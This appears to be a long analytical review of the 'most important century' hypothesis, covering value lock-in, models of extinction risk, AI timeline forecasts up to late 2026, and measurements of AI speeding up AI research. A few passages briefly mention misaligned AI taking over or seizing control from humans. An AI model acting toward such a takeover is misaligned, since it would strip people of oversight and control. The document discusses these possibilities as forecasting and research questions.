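Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lock-in is feasible, which doesn't make it likely. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure about loyalty, because they can't show that they have found every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a completely stagnant society could achieve it. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they say there is fairly robust support for a probability of at least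 20%.

People might not want such a society. Perhaps hardly anyone would create an institution they couldn't later change. Or perhaps most people would reach similar values after enough thought, so it would matter less who created the institution.

Karnofsky and Finnveden et al. both argue that lock-in becomes likely given enough time, because an open society canchoose it at any point and can't later undo that choice. If each century had a 1% chance of permanent lock-in, society would have about a one in 23,000 chance of still being open after 1,000 centuries.

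In that example, though, the chance that lock-in happens this century is still only 1%. Karnofsky answers that digital people could run so fast that a great deal of history would fit into the years before 2100. Finnveden and colleagues add that AGI might speed up wars and shifts of power so much that leaders who only wanted to keep power for their own lifetimes would need far more stable institutions than today's. Once leaders had built those institutions, making them last even longer might take little extra effort. This is a better reason to expect lock-in soon, but it depends on AI speeding up politics as well as research.

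### Hanson's objection

In 2021 Hanson criticised Karnofsky's treatment of lock-in, and in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) he made a similar case against *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". Immortality also doesn't give anyone control of the world, since many immortal beings could keep competing. Permanent lock-in, he argued, requires a power that keeps its own values fixed and defeats everyone else. The only plausible route Hanson found in MacAskill's book was an AI that quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, and he was sceptical of that.

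*AGI and Lock-in* has a reasonable answer to the point about values, which is that AGI could let an institution consult an unchanged copy of its founder or reset its staff every morning. No firm or city has ever been able to do either. But Finnveden and colleagues consider what a dominant institution could do if it existed, and Hanson doubts that one will exist. His objection therefore makes lock-in less likely but still feasible.

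Karnofsky had given three reasons why competition might end. Whoever developed PASTA a few months before everyone else might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives a similar list of things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. He finds it hard to see how, without at least one of these, people could prevent what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks farming spread in this way.

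Karnofsky divides the possible long-run futures into three kinds:

- **Full discretionary lock-in:** governments or coalitions fix whatever features of their societies they like.
- **Predictable competitive dynamics:** competition continues, and the most productive and aggressive digital beings come to fill most of the galaxy.
- **True dynamism:** the future stays open, perhaps because people deliberately protect diversity and even randomness.

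Karnofsky puts in the second group Hanson's picture of the future, in which the population grows until nearly everyone has to work almost all the time to survive. Particular societies might rise and fall, but the general character of life would be predictable. Karnofsky argues that if the kind of future we get is determined this century, this could be the most important century even if the outcome is true dynamism.

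The case that this century's choices could last is weaker for true dynamism than for the other two. A society that is still open in 2100 might lock itself in by 2500, which would make the later century the decisive one. For this century to be decisive, people would have to make openness last, and that requires some of the same mechanisms as lock-in. Hanson warned that any central power strong enough to regulate competition might cause the lock-in it was supposed to prevent.

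Karnofsky was far from confident about lock-in and didn't want his whole argument to depend on it. Even if no feature of society can last, he thought, this could still be the most important century in his weaker sense, and people would still be badly neglecting the likely consequences of advanced AI. He considered doubts about whether AI would change the world quickly more damaging to the hypothesis than doubts about lock-in.

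### What surviving one century is worth

Extinction would be permanent even without AI judges or spare copies to maintain it, so someone who doubts lock-in might still think that this century matters so much because humanity could die out in it. The philosopher David Thorstad, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, disputes this without rejecting longtermist ethics. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that if later centuries are just as dangerous, surviving this one is worth surprisingly little.

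He starts from a simple model that Ord devised.

1. Each century that humanity survives has the value v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r.
2. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, this is only 4v.
3. If humanity survives this century, it gains the value of the century itself and then faces the same future again. Survival is therefore worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r.
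4. Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of survival rises by f × r.
5. The expected gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r, the risk per century. If r is higher, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but survival is worth less because another disaster will probably follow soon. Halving this century's risk gains half of v, the value of one century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only v.

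Future centuries might be worth more than ours, for example because more people will be alive. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, cutting this century's 20% risk by 10% gains 0.5v, and if it grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5v. Value might grow with the cube of time for a while if settlers spread out in every direction, but the gain would still be only about 60v. The gains are limited because people are unlikely to survive to the most valuable centuries if each century has a 20% chance of being the last. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century also adds only about 0.56v in the original model.

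The answer changes if the danger passes, as Sagan and Parfit hoped. Thorstad supposes that the risk stays at 20% for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a lower level. The gain from a cut in this century's risk is then

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × (value of the safe future)

The first part is never more than v. The second can be enormous, because surviving now may allow humanity to reach the safe period. For a 10% cut, Thorstad gets these gains:

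| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the risk never fell, the gain would be 0.1v. The gain can therefore be astronomical only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend has good reason to spend heavily on safety, because a long life may follow. If the same danger lasted a year, making one day safer would hardly change their chance of surviving the year.

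### Why the danger might pass

Thorstad asks what could justify expecting so large a fall in risk. Pessimists say that risk is high because technology has become so powerful, but future technology should be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that neither explained how this would make us thousands of times safer. Ord hoped, for instance, that countries would become more united. But China and India each have more than 15% of the world's population, so if either cared about everyone instead of only its own citizens, the stakes it recognised would grow less than sevenfold.

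Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a better argument. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his economic model, the risk eventually falls towards zero if society divides its resources in the best way. Thorstad objects that the model makes consumption the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also send them towards it. Countries also underspend on safety when most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations.

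*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests that even a constant risk could be far below the 0.1% a year that some economists assume. A lower risk wouldn't change the value of cutting the risk by a fraction f, which is always f × v, but it would make a fixed reduction more valuable. Removing 0.1 percentage points of this century's risk gains 0.005v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 0.2%.

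The same reply makes a stronger point by quoting Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. If the danger ends after two centuries and the risk then falls to one in ten million per century, humanity would have about a billion years. A 10% cut in this century's risk would then gain roughly 160,000v, so even a 1% chance of this scenario contributes about 1,600v. Thorstad has shown how much the value of survival depends on risk falling, but someone who gives that a small probability can still find survival extremely valuable.

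In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the danger by putting civilisation under one controlling power. For the most important century hypothesis, this possibility matters most. A dominant institution that prevented man-made disasters, and faced only Ord's natural risk of one in 10,000 per century, would belong in the last row of the table. But a tyranny could face the same low risk. The value of each century under it, v, might be negative, in which case a lower risk of its ending would make the future worse.

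### Lasting effects other than extinction

In his 2025 Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argued against the view, held by many longtermists, that extinction is a special case because the effects of everything else will fade over time. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears.

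MacAskill also points out that misaligned AI would probably build a civilisation after taking over. Anyone who thinks such a takeover would be bad for the distant future must believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. If people can make that judgement, he sees no clear reason why they couldn't also judge whether the distant future would be better under American or Chinese dominance.

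MacAskill is concerned with effects that could easily have turned out differently, last for a good part of civilisation's existence and change how good we should expect the future to be. He describes several ways to produce such effects, including AI institutions that enforce a constitution.

- **Copied rulers.** If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been Stalin.
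- **Designed populations.** A ruler who chose the preferences of new minds would not need to spy on them, because they would never want to rebel. Even a democracy might entrench its moral mistakes by giving every new mind the views of the day.
- **Self-modification.** Zealots might make themselves incapable of doubting their religion, and social pressure might push ordinary people to fix their political views.
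- **Ownership of the stars.** If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first might keep them indefinitely. The rules for sharing them out, whether by auction or first come, first served, would then have permanent effects.

Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a world government that can hold power for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure another 40. Twenty periods, each twice as long as the last, would total about ten million years, but the government must become more secure with each one. If it had a 10% chance of losing power in every period, it would have only a 12% chance of surviving all twenty. If that chance began at 10% and halved each period, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

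MacAskill estimates that uncertainty about the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, and he expects most of that fall to come from events other than extinction or AI takeover. He presents the estimate as a judgement, not the result of a model. His mechanisms make lasting effects plausible, but people also need to foresee their direction. The American founders could not have planned for superintelligence in 1787, but MacAskill suggests they may turn out to have shaped the distant future if the United States wins the race to build it and builds their liberal values into AI institutions.

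*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to the series this essay belongs to, finds his arguments "surprisingly robust" but doubts that many of the actions he proposes would work. It concludes that the actions should still help on average if this century does have lasting effects.

In January 2026, Forethought published two further essays MacAskill co-wrote, *Beyond Existential Risk* and *AGI and World Government*. His disagreement with people who focus on existential risk is partly about what the term covers. Bostrom's definition includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, as well as extinction. If most harmful kinds of lock-in would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, preventing them counts as reducing existential risk under that definition. MacAskill's argument adds most if many possible futures fall between those outcomes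 and the best ones, such as a stable and pleasant future that is only half as good as one people could have chosen.

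## 2022 to 2026: how AI progress changed the expected date

AI can make this century decisive for the long-run future only if AI that does research arrives before 2100. In 2021 Karnofsky put the probability of that at about two-thirds. By November 2026 a well-known group of forecasters expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, and much of the debate was about which year such AI would arrive rather than whether it would arrive this century.

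### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and her colleagues repeated their 2016 survey in 2022, when 738 researchers replied, and again in 2023, when 2,778 did. As in 2016, they asked some researchers when machines would outdo people at every task, and others when machines would be able to do every job.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
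| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The date by which researchers expected machines to manage every task barely changed in six years. It then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2023 the researchers also gave a 10% chance that machines would manage every task by 2027.

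The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations never closed. Laws and customs that protect human jobs can't explain it, because Grace and her colleagues told respondents to consider only what would be feasible. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, pointed out another inconsistency in the 2016 answers. Researchers who were asked when AI research would be automated chose about 2104, more than 40 years after the date by which machines were expected to be able to do every task, including AI research. He concluded that they weren't thinking very hard about the questions.

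### Forecasts and outcomes

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI appears to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median estimate. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reported, followed in November.

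Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that collects predictions from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd had joined the panel too.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
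| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

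Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on growth or employment.

One error could account for several of the misses in the table. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says he often forecast progress halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He also made the two worst forecasts in the table, although they were more optimistic than most.

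By August 2026, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent predictions and counted four as misses. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei had expected it to write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only hit was the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but the boldest ones about AI doing people's jobs came too early, while forecasters in Todd's table mostly underestimated AI's test scores. That contrast matters for predicting when AI will automate research, which is more like doing a job than passing a test.

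In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario in which AI goes from writing all of a company's code to superintelligence within 2027. That was their most likely year, though their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the climb to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In 2025 most people thought the scenario absurdly fast, but it was more accurate than the typical forecast on the LEAP panel.

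In 2021, Karnofsky estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. It is too early to score this estimate, because 2036 is ten years away and AI has not transformed the world. "More than 10%" is also a minimum, so an early arrival would not contradict it. But his figures put much more of the probability after 2036 than before it, and progress since 2021 fits better with forecasts that put more of it before 2036. Researchers in the 2016 survey had given such AI about a 20% chance by 2036, so his estimate was not unusually bold for its time.

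### Measuring the distance to automated research

In 2021 Karnofsky thought nobody could draw a useful graph of progress towards transformative AI, because experts would disagree about what to put on the vertical axis. He compared forecasting it to watching water heat up. Before the water bubbles, a thermometer can show that it has gone from 70°F to 150°F, and we know it will boil at 212°F. Researchers have since developed several measures of AI progress, but they still disagree about what level would indicate transformative AI.

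The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a single scale. It is good for comparing the speed of progress in different years. But nobody knows what score a system would need to replace a research team, and the index can't measure abilities that none of its tests require.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. Its researchers work out how long various software tasks take a skilled person, then find the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimated that the time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months. Kokotajlo's median guess was that an AI company could do without human programmers once the 80% horizon reached a year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching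 it from an 80% horizon of three hours takes a little over nine doublings. At four months each, that would take until about the middle of 2029.

Kokotajlo himself expected it about a year sooner. People who think the doublings will speed up get much earlier dates than people who don't, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists this as one of the method's "huge weaknesses". Another is that no finite horizon may be enough. The tasks are also software tasks, whereas a scientist may spend years on a question without knowing whether it has an answer. The measure gets harder to use as AI improves, because someone has to establish how long a person would need for tasks that take weeks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research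 are becoming harder to measure.

AI now does original research in mathematics. By Todd's account, it had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. He had put the chance of AI solving something like a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%, because he expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. The gap turned out to be small, which removes one of the better reasons for thinking that AI could never do science. However, mathematics is unusually convenient for AI, because a computer can check a proof in minutes and the work needs no laboratory. PASTA would also have to run experiments that take months and can give misleading results.

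Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own work is automated. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories, some more detailed than others. Claude models investigated how staff did the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude model graded the category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

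By this method, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. The increase is striking even if the grading is rough. It is limited as evidence about science as a whole, because it covers AI research at one company and because the graders were Claude models, which may have shared blind spots. People have presumably handed over the easiest work first, so the 26% figure doesn't mean the company is a quarter of the way to full automation.

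### METR's visit to Anthropic

None of these measures shows whether AI is making AI progress faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team from METR investigated this question at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, the team examined internal test results, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

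The estimate depends heavily on the choice of method and data. Different ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The main measurement left in the published version is the pace of progress on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

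Cotra, who had used biological anchors to forecast transformative AI around 2050, now thinks the report is the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers far more than twofold.

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more training computation. If each supplied half of the old progress and computation stays on trend, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for anything from two to three.
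2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff had informally reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast, which fits suspiciously well. METR (2026) had already warned that such answers show little. Its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report criticised the survey in that report for its small sample and its framing, and cited METR's own research on how badly people estimate their gains from AI.

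Cotra adds that faster researchers would build better AI, which would speed up the researchers again. If that compounds, the simplest extrapolation is that superintelligence arrives within a year.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Within days, the group behind *AI 2027* had moved its forecast earlier. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect one in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They estimated from METR's findings that AI had caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

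Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways, most of which gave 2027. Extrapolating the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try next, gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the model's settings. Extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and doing the same with what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required the speed-up in May to have been small. The similar dates don't strongly confirm one another, because most of the methods use data from the same company over the same few months. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

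Others moved in the same direction. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI that speeds up AI research might start a runaway loop. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected several such changes of mind. Paul Christiano, who had defended the continuous curve of economic history against Garfinkel, now thought that AI could take control from humans within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Dwarkesh Patel, who had pressed Karnofsky on his argument, now expected superintelligence by 2030.

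These people are not all forecasting the same event, and the differences can be worth years.

| Forecast | What counts as success | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI does essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology | About 50% by 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
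| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | As in the "AI alone" row | Less than 50% in 2027 |

Only the forecasts in the first two rows and the one about top experts cover science in general. An AI that met either of the other two forecasts might be no better at cell biology than today's models. Mowshowitz doesn't think this would matter for long, since a company could use such a system to develop a more general one. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

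### Reasons to expect longer

Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but he had become less comfortable with them by the time he wrote *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). One of his objections is that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but not in the computation researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more of it. One published model suggests that if the supply of experimental computation grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

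He also thinks the staff's reports of their speed-up can't be right. On his assumptions, a company needs about 49 times as many researchers to work seven times as fast. If AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company should therefore rather fire 98% of them than give up the AI, and he doubts that many people there would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI. By the same arithmetic, that is a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress about 10–12% faster.

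The OpenAI figure underestimates AI's total contribution because its researchers were choosing between the latest models and the older GPT-5.2, not between AI and no AI. Tadepalli accepts that the true effect is larger than 12%. Still, if extra experiments make progress 1.24 times as fast and AI makes it 1.12 times as fast, together they make it about 1.4 times as fast. That is well short of a doubling, but it matches METR's estimate when other companies' models are included. The case for 2027 depends heavily on which of METR's estimates is more accurate.

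Google DeepMind's recovery also makes him doubt that AI assistance determines which company leads. Its new Gemini models caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on public tests, although its measurements of research automation are closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic may have much better models that it hasn't released.

### What might still be missing

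Automating most of a job can still leave the whole job slow if people must do the rest. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers a limiting case in which coding and other work must increase in proportion. If programmers spend half their time on other work, even instant coding can at most double their output. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people had to do the remaining 10%, output could rise at most tenfold. The date of full automation therefore depends more on the last ability AI gains than on the average of its abilities.

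The most likely candidate is good judgement on questions where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right. Developers train AI by scoring its attempts, which is easy for a proof or a program because it either works or doesn't. Scoring a decision to abandon a promising theory is much harder, because it may take ten years to find out whether the decision was right. METR's evidence from Anthropic comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show how fast AI is improving at tasks without them.

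AI may also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. Chemists, for example, learn from spilled reagents and failed reactions that never reach a journal. Experiments in AI research, by contrast, are computer programs, and a company can run thousands of them in a day. Tadepalli points out that people who expect a long wait usually accept that AI could automate AI research, but doubt that this would lead to AI surpassing humans in every field. He finds that doubt plausible but hasn't made up his mind, and METR's report provides no evidence for or against it.

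If AI lacks an ability that PASTA requires, the length of the delay depends on what it takes to supply that ability. Automated AI researchers might find a better algorithm in months, but if the ability requires years of data from laboratories and factories, making those researchers ten times as fast would help much less. Even with a thirty-year delay, PASTA would arrive before 2060, the year by which Karnofsky had given it only an even chance of arriving.

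## 2025 and 2026: how fast the world would change once AI can do research

Karnofsky's claims about the importance of AI that can do research depend on the rest of the world then changing quickly, which he thought was the weakest part of his argument. In 2021 he wrote that the effects he described would follow if AI automated everything science needs, but might be far smaller if it automated only 99%. AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for a regulator's approval. Even if it needed no help from people, it might spend most of its time waiting for results. He also suspected that some researchers who forecast AI able to do every task were imagining something slightly weaker.

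### The work that stays slow

Computer engineers have a formula for this problem, known as Amdahl's law. If a share h of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes s times as fast, the speed of the whole is

1 / ( h + (1 − h)/s )

| Share of research that stays slow | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
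| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Research would be much slower with the last 1% left unautomated than with full automation, but at 100 times today's speed it would still make a century's progress in a year. Karnofsky may therefore have conceded too much. The objection is much stronger if the slow share is 10% or 50%, and that share has to be measured by time rather than by the number of tasks.

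Clinical trials, for example, can take 10 to 15 years, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). If a drug needed two years in the laboratory and ten in trials, instant laboratory work would get it to patients in ten years instead of twelve, only 1.2 times as fast. Companies could test more drugs at once, so more would arrive each year, but anyone who needed the result of one trial to design the next would still have to wait.

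Karnofsky accepted most of the objection. He replied that AI wouldn't have to automate the whole economy, because a few industries might be enough. If AI kept developing more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, these could supply the energy, materials and computing power to make more of them. People could go on running schools and hospitals at the usual speed.

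This shortens the list of things AI must automate, but those left are hard to automate. A chip factory relies on a huge network of suppliers, and any supplier that still depended on people could hold up the loop. Karnofsky admitted he hadn't shown convincingly that AI could avoid such bottlenecks, and hoped someone else would look into it.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to show that progress would be fast anyway. It argues that AI is more likely than not to bring a century of technological progress within a decade. If the discoveries of the century after 1925 had come in ten years, people would have walked on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

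The argument starts from two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort, measured by how many human researchers it would take to make the same contribution, was growing much faster when the argument was published.

1. The computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year.
2. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. In late 2022 it cost $20 to process a million tokens (pieces of words) with GPT-3.5, and by early 2025 a better model did it for about four cents.
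3. Together these trends allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year. That is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

While AI contributes very little to research, even growth this fast hardly affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the total grows almost as fast as AI's contribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI was fairly likely to reach that point within two decades. They left out gains from making each AI researcher more capable, which would make growth even faster.

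They allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find, and people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. With both included, making a century's progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. Human research effort growing at 4% a year would increase about 50-fold in a century. The shorter period needs a larger increase because most of the extra researchers arrive near the end of it.

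They then consider how AI research effort might grow in the decade after it matches human effort.

| Growth over the decade | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

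In their model, even the conservative case gives more than 300 years of progress in ten years. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the required growth from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Growth in the conservative case still exceeds the higher figure by a factor of a thousand.

That margin helps only with problems that more thinking can solve. If 10% of research still takes as long as it does now, even ten million times as much thinking makes research at most ten times faster, which is just enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. If 20% does, the limit is five times.

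MacAskill and Moorhouse give three replies. First, overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine made no progress. Second, researchers with almost unlimited time to think could design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Third, AI researchers could master many fields at once, or spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on one problem.

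The second reply is the most useful to Karnofsky, because it suggests that the slow share could shrink. The first helps him less, because he needs progress in particular technologies, such as robots and space probes, and a century's worth of new mathematics would not by itself be enough to produce them.

### When AI that improves AI speeds up

The case for very rapid change assumes a software feedback loop, in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

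Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed amount of hardware. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take:

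| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is still improving itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence from several kinds of software that r is generally above 1, but give an accelerating loop only a roughly even chance. The acceleration would have to stop eventually, but they think the limit is a long way off, since by some measures AI systems need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do.

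The table leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments. If the supply is fixed, a million more researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how far extra research labour can replace extra computing power. Their two models gave conflicting results, so the data don't show whether limited computing power would stop the loop.

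Each trip around the loop also takes time, because the new system has to be trained before it can help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this delay matters more than recent economic models imply. Growth can approach infinity at a particular date only if the time for each trip shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a trip always took at least a month, growth could still be faster than exponential, with a larger percentage gain each month than the last, but it would never become infinite.

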